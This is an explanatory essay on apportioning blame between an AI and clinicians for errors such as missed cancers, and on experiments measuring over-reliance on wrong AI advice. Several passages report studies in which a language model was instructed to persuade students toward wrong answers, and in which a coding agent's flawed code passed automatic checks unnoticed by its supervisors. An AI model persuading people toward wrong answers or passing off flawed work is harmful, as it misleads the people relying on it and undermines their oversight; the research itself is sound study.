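| AI's error, then hurry | 30 − 5 = 25 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Hurry, then AI's error | 60 − 10 = 50 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 37.5 | 17.5 |

The averages add up to 55, so the AI's share is 68% and the doctor's is 32%. Assigning each failure the misses it causes alone and splitting the other 25 equally gives the same result.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives three conditions as a reason to choose this rule over others. The shares should add up to the total, a party's name should not affect its share, and a party's share should not fall if it adds at least as much to every possible group as before. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, so any other split breaks at least one of them.

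The 68% is an average over many scans and may not be right for any single patient. For example, the rates in the table could arise if doctors miss 5 cancers whatever happens, 25 because of the AI's error alone, 5 because of the hurry alone, and 25 only because of both. The AI's share is then 100% for some patients, 0% for others, and 50% for those whose cancers were missed only because of both, so it isn't 68% for any patient.

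### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each cause came to being decisive in a single case. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), people allocate responsibility in roughly this way.

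These degrees are not shares of a total. If it took both a wrong all-clear and a hurried reading to miss a cancer, each failure has a degree of 1. But if the hospital calls patients back only when the AI and the doctor both flag the scan, and both miss the tumour, each miss has a degree of 1/2, because correcting one would change the outcome only if the other were corrected too.

The formula also ignores some differences between the parties. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that the degree depends only on the smallest group of parties whose changes would suffice, not on how many such groups a party belongs to. Suppose a doctor could find a cancer only by reading the full scan and getting a correct flag from at least one of two AI tools. If the doctor and both tools fail, each has a degree of 1/2, even though no correction could have worked without the doctor.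 The Shapley value is 2/3 for the doctor and 1/6 for each tool.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both people should have a degree of responsibility of 1 (the paper gives 1/2, apparently by mistake). They suggest giving heavier loads more weight, but that doesn't help here because the weights matter only when something else has to change first.

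Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting, or should have considered possible. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

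This approach can clear everyone of blame when many people contribute. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen who share a lake that will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so none believes that his own restraint would make a difference. If we judge each fisherman only by what he could have changed alone, none of them is to blame.

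Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They calculate how much its members could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and discount the result if coordinating would have been burdensome. They do the same for every smaller group, then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among individuals.

We can apply this to the missed cancers, with the developer in place of the AI, since the model can't coordinate with anyone. If we ignore the burden of making improvements, the developer alone could prevent 50 misses, the doctor alone 30, and both together 55. The Shapley value is again 37.5 for the developer and 17.5 for the doctor. But suppose that reading every scan fully would be so burdensome that we count any plan that includes it at half its effect. The doctor alone now counts for 15, and the best plan for the group is to improve only the AI, which prevents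 50. The developer's share rises to 42.5 out of 50, or 85%, and the doctor's falls to 7.5, or 15%. The miss rates haven't changed, so the shares now reflect what we can reasonably ask of a busy doctor as well as causal contribution.

### How much of the decision comes from the person?

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) instead measure how much of the uncertainty about the final decision remains once the AI's output is known. Their formula is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Y is the AI's output, Z is the final decision, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for an outcome we can predict with certainty. The ratio is 0 if the AI's output always determines the decision, and 1 if the decision doesn't depend on the output.

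On the 1,000 scans, doctors with the AI miss 110 cancers, or 11%. Before we know the AI's output, our uncertainty about whether the doctor will find a given cancer is about 0.50 bits. Doctors miss 5.6% of the cancers the AI flags, so 0.31 bits of uncertainty remain for those scans. They miss 60% of the cancers it clears, which leaves 0.97 bits. Weighted by the 900 flagged and 100 cleared scans, the average is about 0.376 bits. Dividing this by 0.50 gives the human's share, about 0.75.

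ResQu measures who determines the choice, not who causes harm, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the doctors caused 75% of the misses. If we turned every find into a miss and every miss into a find, the doctors would miss 890 cancers instead of 110, but ResQu would still be 0.75. A doctor who always did the opposite of what the AI suggested would score 0, because we could predict every decision from the AI's output.

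Douer and Meyer developed ResQu for intelligent systems and automation in general, and they demonstrate it on an autonomous weapon with a human operator. In their main numerical example, the operator makes every final decision, but ResQu drops below 20% once the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. So requiring a human to have the final say doesn't guarantee that the human contributes much.

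*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares the theory with people's behaviour in two experiments. In the first, 60 students acted as factory inspectors and decided from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, while a red or green indicator showed a system's classification of the item. The theoretical value in the table is for a perfectly rational inspector, and the measured value comes from the students' choices. The students also rated statements about their own contribution on a seven-point scale.

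| Student's ability | System's ability | Theoretical | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The theory did well except when students with low ability used the better system. These students contributed far more to the decisions than they should have, which made the decisions worse than if they had followed the indicator.

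In the second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two equally capable systems. One weighted the two kinds of error the same way the students' payments did. The other was so biased toward catching defects that it showed red for 65% of the good items. The theory predicted that the human contribution would rise from 12% with the first system to 73% with the second, and the measured values were 43% and 85%. The students also felt more responsible with the second system. In both experiments, how responsible students felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

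Other people may judge a worker's responsibility very differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a dairy where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and an operator then starts the cleaning. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and signals that a full tank is empty. But more than 99.9% of alerts are right, so the cheapest policy is always to comply, even when the operator has doubts. An operator who follows this policy has a ResQu of 0.

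Douer and colleagues described a case in which an operator complied with a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator assigned the operator in the case little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar ratings. The researchers consider such high ratings potentially unfair, but the ratings and ResQu partly measure different things. ResQu gives an average over many alerts, while the managers were judging a single alert, when the operator could have asked the supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. Pressing the button was also plainly a but-for cause of the loss.

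### Following the effect of one action

We have assumed so far that the doctors hurried because the hospital was busy. If they hurried because the AI had cleared the scans, a correct flag would also have made them read more carefully. Misses would then have fallen from 60 to 5, so the AI's error accounts for all 55 extra misses, not just 37.5. The doctors may still have been at fault, because they could have read the scans fully despite the all-clear.

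How much of this effect ran through the doctors' pace also depends on the order in which we make the changes. If we first have the doctors read at the pace they would have kept after a flag, but leave the all-clear on the screen, misses fall from 60 to 30. Replacing the all-clear with a flag then prevents another 25, so in this order the change of pace accounts for 30 of the 55 extra misses. If we replace the all-clear first, the flag prevents 50 misses and the change of pace only 5.

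*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) deals with longer chains of decisions. In its simulation of sepsis treatment, an AI recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden the AI and chosen drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

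This action could have helped both by changing the patient's condition and by changing what the AI and the clinician did next. To separate the two effects, the researchers calculate what would have happened if only the later decisions had changed, with the patient otherwise responding as if step 10 were the same. The later decisions account for 45.6% of the total effect, and the change in the patient's condition accounts for the other 54.4%.

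The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the AI and the clinician, because the separate effects of their later decisions don't add up to that total. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum was off by as much as 95%. They suggest that we might expect a clinician to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond later. On that view, the clinician would get 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10 instead of all of it.

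The remaining 26.5% is attributed to what the AI would have recommended later, not to the step 10 recommendation that the clinician accepted. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the consequences of one action, so their method doesn't divide responsibility between the person who took bad advice and the AI that gave it. The percentages also depend on assumptions about how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment, and the researchers acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

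### When asking for help would have changed nothing

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) assign responsibility by rules instead of shares in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their setting, the AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a human. The human is responsible for errors in flagged cases. The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for every error in unflagged cases, whether avoidable (a human working alone would have decided correctly) or inevitable (the human would have made the same error).

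Suppose the AI decides alone on the 100 scans it wrongly clears, and so misses all 100 cancers. A doctor working alone would have caught 70 of them, so the AI's failure to ask for help caused 70 misses. Under the rules, however, the AI and its designer are responsible for all 100.

The researchers tested their rules on chest X-rays, with a stronger image-recognition model standing in for the human. The system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. Under these rules, the AI and its designer were responsible for 156 of the errors, although flagging would have prevented only 73.

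Qi and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but justify it on the grounds that an AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. This is a reasonable standard to impose on a developer, since the AI can't predict which of its errors a human would have caught. But failing to meet the standard doesn't by itself mean that the AI caused the harm, and courts treat these as separate questions.

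### What the shares depend on

The 68% compares the AI's error with a correct flag. To compare it with no AI instead, we need to know how many cancers a hurried doctor would miss alone. Suppose it is 40. A wrong all-clear adds no misses to a full reading, because doctors miss 30 either way, but it adds 20 to a hurried reading. The AI's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 20, which is 10, and the doctor's is 20. Changing the comparison therefore lowers the AI's share from 68% to 33%, although neither the AI nor the doctor did anything differently.

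*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), a paper on training AI agents, shows how much freedom there is in choosing a baseline. To work out which actions led to a reward, its method can compare each action with a random one, with the choice of some reference policy, or with what the same agent usually does. The paper mostly uses the agent's usual behaviour, which makes sense in training but would be a strange way to assign blame. A doctor who hurries through every scan would get no share of the blame for the misses, because hurrying is usual for that doctor.

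Shares also depend on how we group the parties. Suppose the AI's wrong all-clears require both a flaw in the developer's model and a hospital's failure to install an update. The doctor, developer and hospital can then be added in six possible orders. The doctor's hurry adds 5 misses in four of them and 30 in the other two, so the doctor's share drops from 32% to 24%. If instead either the flaw or the missing update is enough to cause the wrong all-clears, the doctor's share rises to 39%. Neither case changes the doctor's conduct or the four miss rates.

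Qi and colleagues also object that the Shapley value assigns more blame to whoever contributes more to the task. For example, a doctor who misses 5% of 900 cancers misses 45, and one who misses 20% of 100 misses 20. If we compare both with doctors who never miss a cancer, the first doctor's share of the harm is 69%, even though their miss rate is a quarter of the second doctor's. The share is a reasonable measure of where the misses came from, but a poor measure of how badly each doctor performed.

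### Is there a true share to find?

Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Alex Kaiserman has argued that one cause can contribute more than another, and that wrongdoers should be liable in proportion to their contribution. Carolina Sartorio denies that causation comes in degrees. If she is right, a court can't find the AI's true causal share of a missed cancer, because no such share exists.

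People often describe a harm as mostly due to one thing. They may mean that one party behaved worse, that its failure more often leads to harm, or that it was responsible for more of the cases in a group. None of these requires one cause of a single event to be bigger than another, though the wording seems to suggest degrees. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite a 1968 argument by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the taste of a stew. The taste comes from how the ingredients combine, so we can't say how much of it is due to any one ingredient.

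In the example, the dispute affects only some of the misses. The AI's error alone produces 25 and the hurry alone produces 5, and we can count these without a theory of degrees. The other 25 require both, as in the stew example. The Shapley value splits these equally because it treats parties with identical effects identically, not because anyone has found that each did half. If we leave their division open, the AI's share could be from 25 to 50 of the 55 misses, or 45% to 91%.

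### Could courts use these shares?

The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey think the Shapley value suits tort law. In *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013), they call a division of damages acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. In the example, a wrongdoer could reasonably object to paying for more misses than would disappear without its failure. The AI side therefore pays for at most 50 misses and the doctor for at most 30. Each must cover what the other doesn't, so the AI side pays for at least 25 and the doctor for at least 5. Splitting the remaining 25 equally is one acceptable division, but there are others.

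A court can choose among them by weighting the parties by how badly they behaved. If it thinks the doctor's hurry was four times as bad as the developer's carelessness, it can assign 20 of the disputed 25 misses to the doctor and 5 to the developer. The developer then pays for 30 of the 55 misses, or 55%, and the doctor pays for 25, or 45%. Misconduct can shift the shares, but only within limits set by the causal facts. The jury that assigned Tesla 33% in *Benavides* had no such limits.

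Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this approach fits the Restatement (Third), which also uses two steps. A court first separates any parts of the damage it can trace to particular parties, then divides the rest by responsibility. The method also works where but-for effects fail completely, as with the two merging fires, which each have a but-for effect of zero but a Shapley value of one half. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, also by Ferey and Dehez, applies it to such cases. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) recommends it for companies that have to share the compensation for a price-fixing cartel.

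The shares are hard to calculate in a lawsuit over AI advice because the calculation requires four miss rates, and a hospital's records may contain only one of them. A single missed cancer also can't be divided into shares such as 45% or 91%, as a group of misses can, so the first step of the Restatement's procedure has nothing to separate. Even a large causal share doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The Shapley value seems more useful for dividing a large settlement among companies that have already accepted liability than for deciding one patient's case.

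The table compares numbers someone might give as "the AI's part" in the missed cancers. Unless otherwise noted, the results are for the 100 wrongly cleared scans.

| Number | What it measures | Result in the example | Do the numbers add up to a fixed total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for effect | Misses that disappear if we correct only one failure | AI 50, doctor 30, with 55 to explain | No |
| Probability of necessity | The chance that a doctor alone would have found this patient's cancer | 50% to 100% | No |
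| Shapley value | Misses a failure adds, averaged over every order | AI 37.5 (68%), doctor 17.5 (32%) | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | How close a failure came to deciding one outcome | 1 for each failure if the miss needed both | No |
| Share of group blameworthiness | What a party could have helped prevent, allowing for cost | Developer 85%, doctor 15% if full readings are costly | Yes |
| ResQu | How much of the final decision the AI's output leaves open | 0.75 for the human on all 1,000 scans | Yes, with 0.25 for the AI's output |
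| Effect decomposition | The routes by which one action changed the outcome | 30 misses through the doctors' pace, 25 directly | Yes, but the split depends on the order |
| Qi and colleagues' rules | Who failed to meet a standard for requesting help | The AI and its designer answer for all 100 misses if the AI decides alone | The rules give no shares |
| A jury's percentage | Fault and causal connection combined, among parties that acted wrongfully | Nothing for the AI itself, and 0% for a developer that did nothing wrong | Yes |

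## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

The invented example assumes that a wrong all-clear doubles the number of cancers doctors miss. Experiments can measure effects like this. In them, people follow wrong advice anywhere from about 10% to about 90% of the time. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as following the advice and in how sure people were of their own answer beforehand.

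### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley made a similar distinction between "misuse", or over-reliance on automation, and "disuse", or neglect of it. They thought false alarms were a common reason for disuse, because people stop responding to a system that keeps warning them about nothing.

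People who rely too much on a computer can fail to act because it gave no alert (an error of omission) or act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission). *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of those events. Students with the computer also often followed its recommendations even when these contradicted other instruments that they knew to be fully reliable.

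A doctor who misses a cancer because the AI cleared the scan makes an error of omission, while one who orders an unnecessary biopsy because of the AI's false alarm makes an error of commission.

### What an experiment can show

In the most common design, people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI, and 20 of them used a step-by-step procedure of this kind.

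Suppose the doctors in our example first read all 1,000 scans alone and then see the AI's output. If the totals stay the same and the AI never turns anyone away from a correct output, the results are:

| First reading and AI output | Scans | Doctor keeps the first reading | Doctor switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds the cancer, AI wrongly clears it | 70 | 40 | 30 (over-reliance) |
| Doctor misses the cancer, AI wrongly clears it | 30 | 30 | 0 |
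| Doctor misses the cancer, AI flags it | 120 | 50 (under-reliance) | 70 |
| Doctor finds the cancer, AI flags it | 780 | 780 | 0 |

The doctors end up agreeing with 60 of the AI's 100 wrong all-clears. But in 30 of those cases they had already missed the cancer before they saw the AI's output, so their agreement is no evidence that the AI influenced them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that we can't infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. In the other 30 cases, the doctors had found the cancer and changed their minds after seeing the all-clear. This is good evidence that the AI caused the misses, but not proof, because people also change their answers for other reasons.

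This design requires doctors to record a first reading, so they have to look at the scan properly. The experiment therefore can't detect cases where a doctor skims a scan because the AI has already cleared it, which makes it poorly suited to measuring errors of omission.

The main alternative is to randomly assign people correct advice, wrong advice or none. They don't have to answer before seeing the advice, so the result includes the effect of skimming. However, the result is an average, so we can't tell which people the advice misled. Measuring how much worse wrong advice is than no AI also requires a condition with no advice, which the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

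Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI and 62% of the time with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect. With them, accuracy was 64%.

### Formulas for reliance

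If the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight on advice:

Weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For example, if a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the AI estimates 60% and the doctor settles on 50%, the doctor has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the AI's figure, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula doesn't measure whether people were right to move.

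Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that take correctness into account. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects after correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice
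- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

In our example, relative AI reliance is 70/120, or 58%, and relative self-reliance is 40/70, or 57%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. We need both numbers, since a change that raises one may lower the other.

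### Physicians and language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with advice from CORA, a system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when CORA was right and kept 64.6% of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

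The second figure comes from only 48 decisions, and in 17 of them the physician gave up a right answer. Final answers alone can also be misleading. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's final answer was wrong in 61 of those 92. But in 44 of the 61, the physician had been wrong from the start.

When a physician and CORA both started out right, the physician switched to a wrong answer in only 6 of 473 decisions, or about 1%, compared with 35% when the physician started out right and CORA was wrong. Ordinary second thoughts therefore probably explain few of the 17 switches made when CORA was wrong, although CORA's agreement may have discouraged second thoughts when it was right.

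A 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors, and the other half got deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

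The effect of each wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because the score averages all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone saw the errors. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell from the trial how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone.

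### Does experience protect people?

More experienced people usually resist wrong advice better, but experience is far from complete protection. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced readers nearly in half. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced readers did almost as badly as beginners, with their accuracy falling from 81.3% to 24.8%.

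In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed images of moles to 623 people without medical training and asked them to decide which were melanomas. Each person saw ten images that the AI classified correctly and two that it got wrong. When a language model explained the AI's answer, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. In a separate experiment with 153 primary care physicians and a harder task, wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy.

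Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall against wrong AI advice. Xu and colleagues' finding that medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task supports that reading. But some of the physicians' apparent resistance to errors may have been reluctance to follow the AI at all. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, yet only about 33% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right after they had seen its advice. Wrong advice also had few chances to change a right answer, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI.

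Weaker performers also seem to defer more. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the most deferential users were the worst at the task without AI. Among people without medical training, the most deferential got 65.8% right alone, while the rest got 72.5%. However, Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they misjudged both images that the AI got wrong. Someone who would have misjudged both without AI also meets this definition, so the group will include weak performers whom the AI never influenced.

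### Does a bad track record make people more careful?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI's bad record made people less likely to follow its wrong advice only if they learned that the earlier advice had been wrong. In one of the experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received AI advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, which was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), the AI always recommended the wrong answer.

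Some students discussed each question with the model GPT-4.5, which had instructions to persuade them. Others saw only a one-line hint giving an answer. The table gives the share who abandoned their right answer to the fifth question:

| AI's earlier advice | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
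| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that a bad record made the model more persuasive. But it clearly didn't make students much more careful. A doctor may learn months later, or never, that a cleared patient had cancer, so the columns without feedback may be closer to ordinary work.

People's confidence in their own answers also matters. In an earlier experiment with 128 students and no feedback, Jones and colleagues used the question each student was least sure about for the final test. Students changed their answers after seeing the model's advice 88% to 90% of the time, whatever the model's record. The model may not have caused all of these changes, because unsure people often change their minds anyway. By the researchers' formula, about 40% would switch by chance on such questions,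 compared with about 3% for the confident answers in the table.

The students had some ability to recognize a bad argument. In the first conversation, before the model had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. These were questions students felt confident about. On the questions they were least sure about, the model was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

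In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the model with human advisers. Participants adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. So people may follow wrong AI advice partly because they follow advice in general.

### Explanations, sources and expressions of doubt

Explanations seem to make people follow advice more without making them much better at spotting errors. In the experiment with moles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points when participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and by 21.1 points when they also saw a language model's explanation. The explanation also increased the benefit of correct advice, from 8.6 points to 13.4.

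*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern with richer interfaces. With one version, participants followed 67.8% of correct advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of correct advice but rejected only 35.4% of wrong advice, so they were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was right.

Sources seem more likely to help, because people can check them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which sources led users to reject more incorrect answers from language models. The CORA study suggests that this depends on whether readers think the sources support the answer. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited passages supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't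 assign citation quality at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been more plausible to begin with.

*Is That Clear?* also cites evidence that people rely less on a language model that expresses uncertainty in first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure". This helps only if the model expresses more doubt when it is wrong. If it hedged every answer equally, people might also follow less of its good advice.

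Researchers have not yet found a reliable remedy. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention made people's reliance on AI more appropriate, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect.

### Time pressure and who judges first

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias also increases with the difficulty of verifying an AI's output, and *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people over-rely less when checking is more worthwhile to them. Time pressure presumably matters for the same reason. In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), AI users said that they evaluated output less carefully when they were in a hurry. These are self-reports, though, and don't measure how many extra errors a given amount of pressure causes.

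A simple precaution is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues compared this with showing the advice first. Among physicians who saw a language model's explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among people without medical training, it was 8.4 points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

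However, final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Judging first may therefore change which errors people make more than how many they make. It also takes time, so a hospital that requires a full independent reading of every scan loses much of the time an AI might save.

### People who supervise agents

People who use an agent often have to judge finished work instead of a recommendation. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

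Participants failed to fix the hidden flaw in 43 of 71 attempts, or 61%. In 34 of those 43 attempts, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had run general checks that could not have revealed the problem. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the flaws and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught the hidden flaw in 12 of 24 attempts when the checks had visibly failed in the task just before, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one flawless task in between. The second group is very small. Some tasks were also harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

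Participants also spent about twice as long on tasks in which they fixed the flaw. That may mean careful checking works, but fixing a flaw also takes time. The 61% measures how often supervision failed. It doesn't show how many flaws the agent added, because nobody did the tasks without the agent and we don't know how many similar flaws the participants would have written themselves.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

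### When people ignore correct advice

In the CORA study, ignoring good advice led to more wrong answers than following bad advice. Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 decisions when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 when it was wrong. This is partly because CORA was usually right, so physicians had more chances to ignore good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right three-quarters of the time, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice.

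*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 physicians, found signs that physicians didn't make full use of a language model's abilities. Physicians with access to the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access may have rejected good advice, or they may not have asked the questions that would have produced it.

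In our example, doctors miss 50 cancers that the AI correctly flags. If a correct flag never makes a doctor miss a cancer, the doctors would have missed all 50 without the AI too. But an ignored flag harms a patient as seriously as a wrong all-clear does, so the hospital should count both when it decides how to present the AI's output.

An AI can also make people ignore its good advice, for instance by raising so many false alarms that doctors stop paying attention. If a doctor then dismisses a correct flag, the earlier false alarms may be part of the cause. Researchers would not detect this effect if they analyzed each answer separately.

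### Is it a mistake to trust a system that is usually right?

We call a decision over-reliance because the advice turned out to be wrong, but the person didn't know that when deciding. If the physicians in the CORA study had always adopted its answer, they would have given up all 48 answers that they had right and CORA had wrong, instead of 17. But they would also have corrected 171 wrong answers instead of 110. Their accuracy would have been 87.5% instead of 82.6%, because the extra corrections would have outweighed the extra errors. Always complying with the dairy's alerts was the cheapest policy for the same reason.

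*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a better standard for judging reliance on AI than the outcome of each case. It compares each person with a hypothetical decision-maker who makes the best possible use of that person's predictions and the AI's recommendations. If this decision-maker would also have followed the wrong advice, following it was reasonable even though the result was bad.

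By this standard, some deference is still a mistake. The students in the flight simulator knew their instruments were more reliable than the computer, and the programmers knew that passing the automatic checks did not guarantee correct code. Even a sensible habit of deference can defeat the purpose of having a second reader, because a doctor who always agrees with the AI does not give the hospital a second opinion.

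Whether the doctor's trust was reasonable matters for fault, but not for whether the AI's all-clear caused the miss.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

We can't use a rate of deference from an experiment as the rate of harm in a hospital, because harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the person would have been right alone:

Share of cases that wrong advice spoils = share in which the AI is wrong × share of those that the person would have got right × share of those in which the person gives in

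In our example, this is 10% × 70% × 43%, or 3% of scans. In the CORA study, it is 12.5% × 52% × 35%, or about 2.3% of decisions. Experimenters often give the AI a higher error rate than a real product would have, to observe enough errors. The mammography experiment and the trial in Pakistan both did this.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI assistance for pathologists, reports much lower figures. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its wrong answer in 12 of them. That is 10% of the wrong answers but only 0.2% of all readings. A hospital with an equally accurate system and equally careful pathologists would have far fewer such errors than the mammography experiment might suggest.

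But we can't just multiply the deference rates from experiments by a lower error rate. As a system improves, people may check it less, as some AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues they did. Real errors also tend to occur on different cases from the errors that researchers insert. A researcher can insert an error into an easy case, where most doctors would have been right. An AI may make more of its own errors on difficult cases, where fewer doctors would have been right, but those who would have been are less confident and so easier to persuade.

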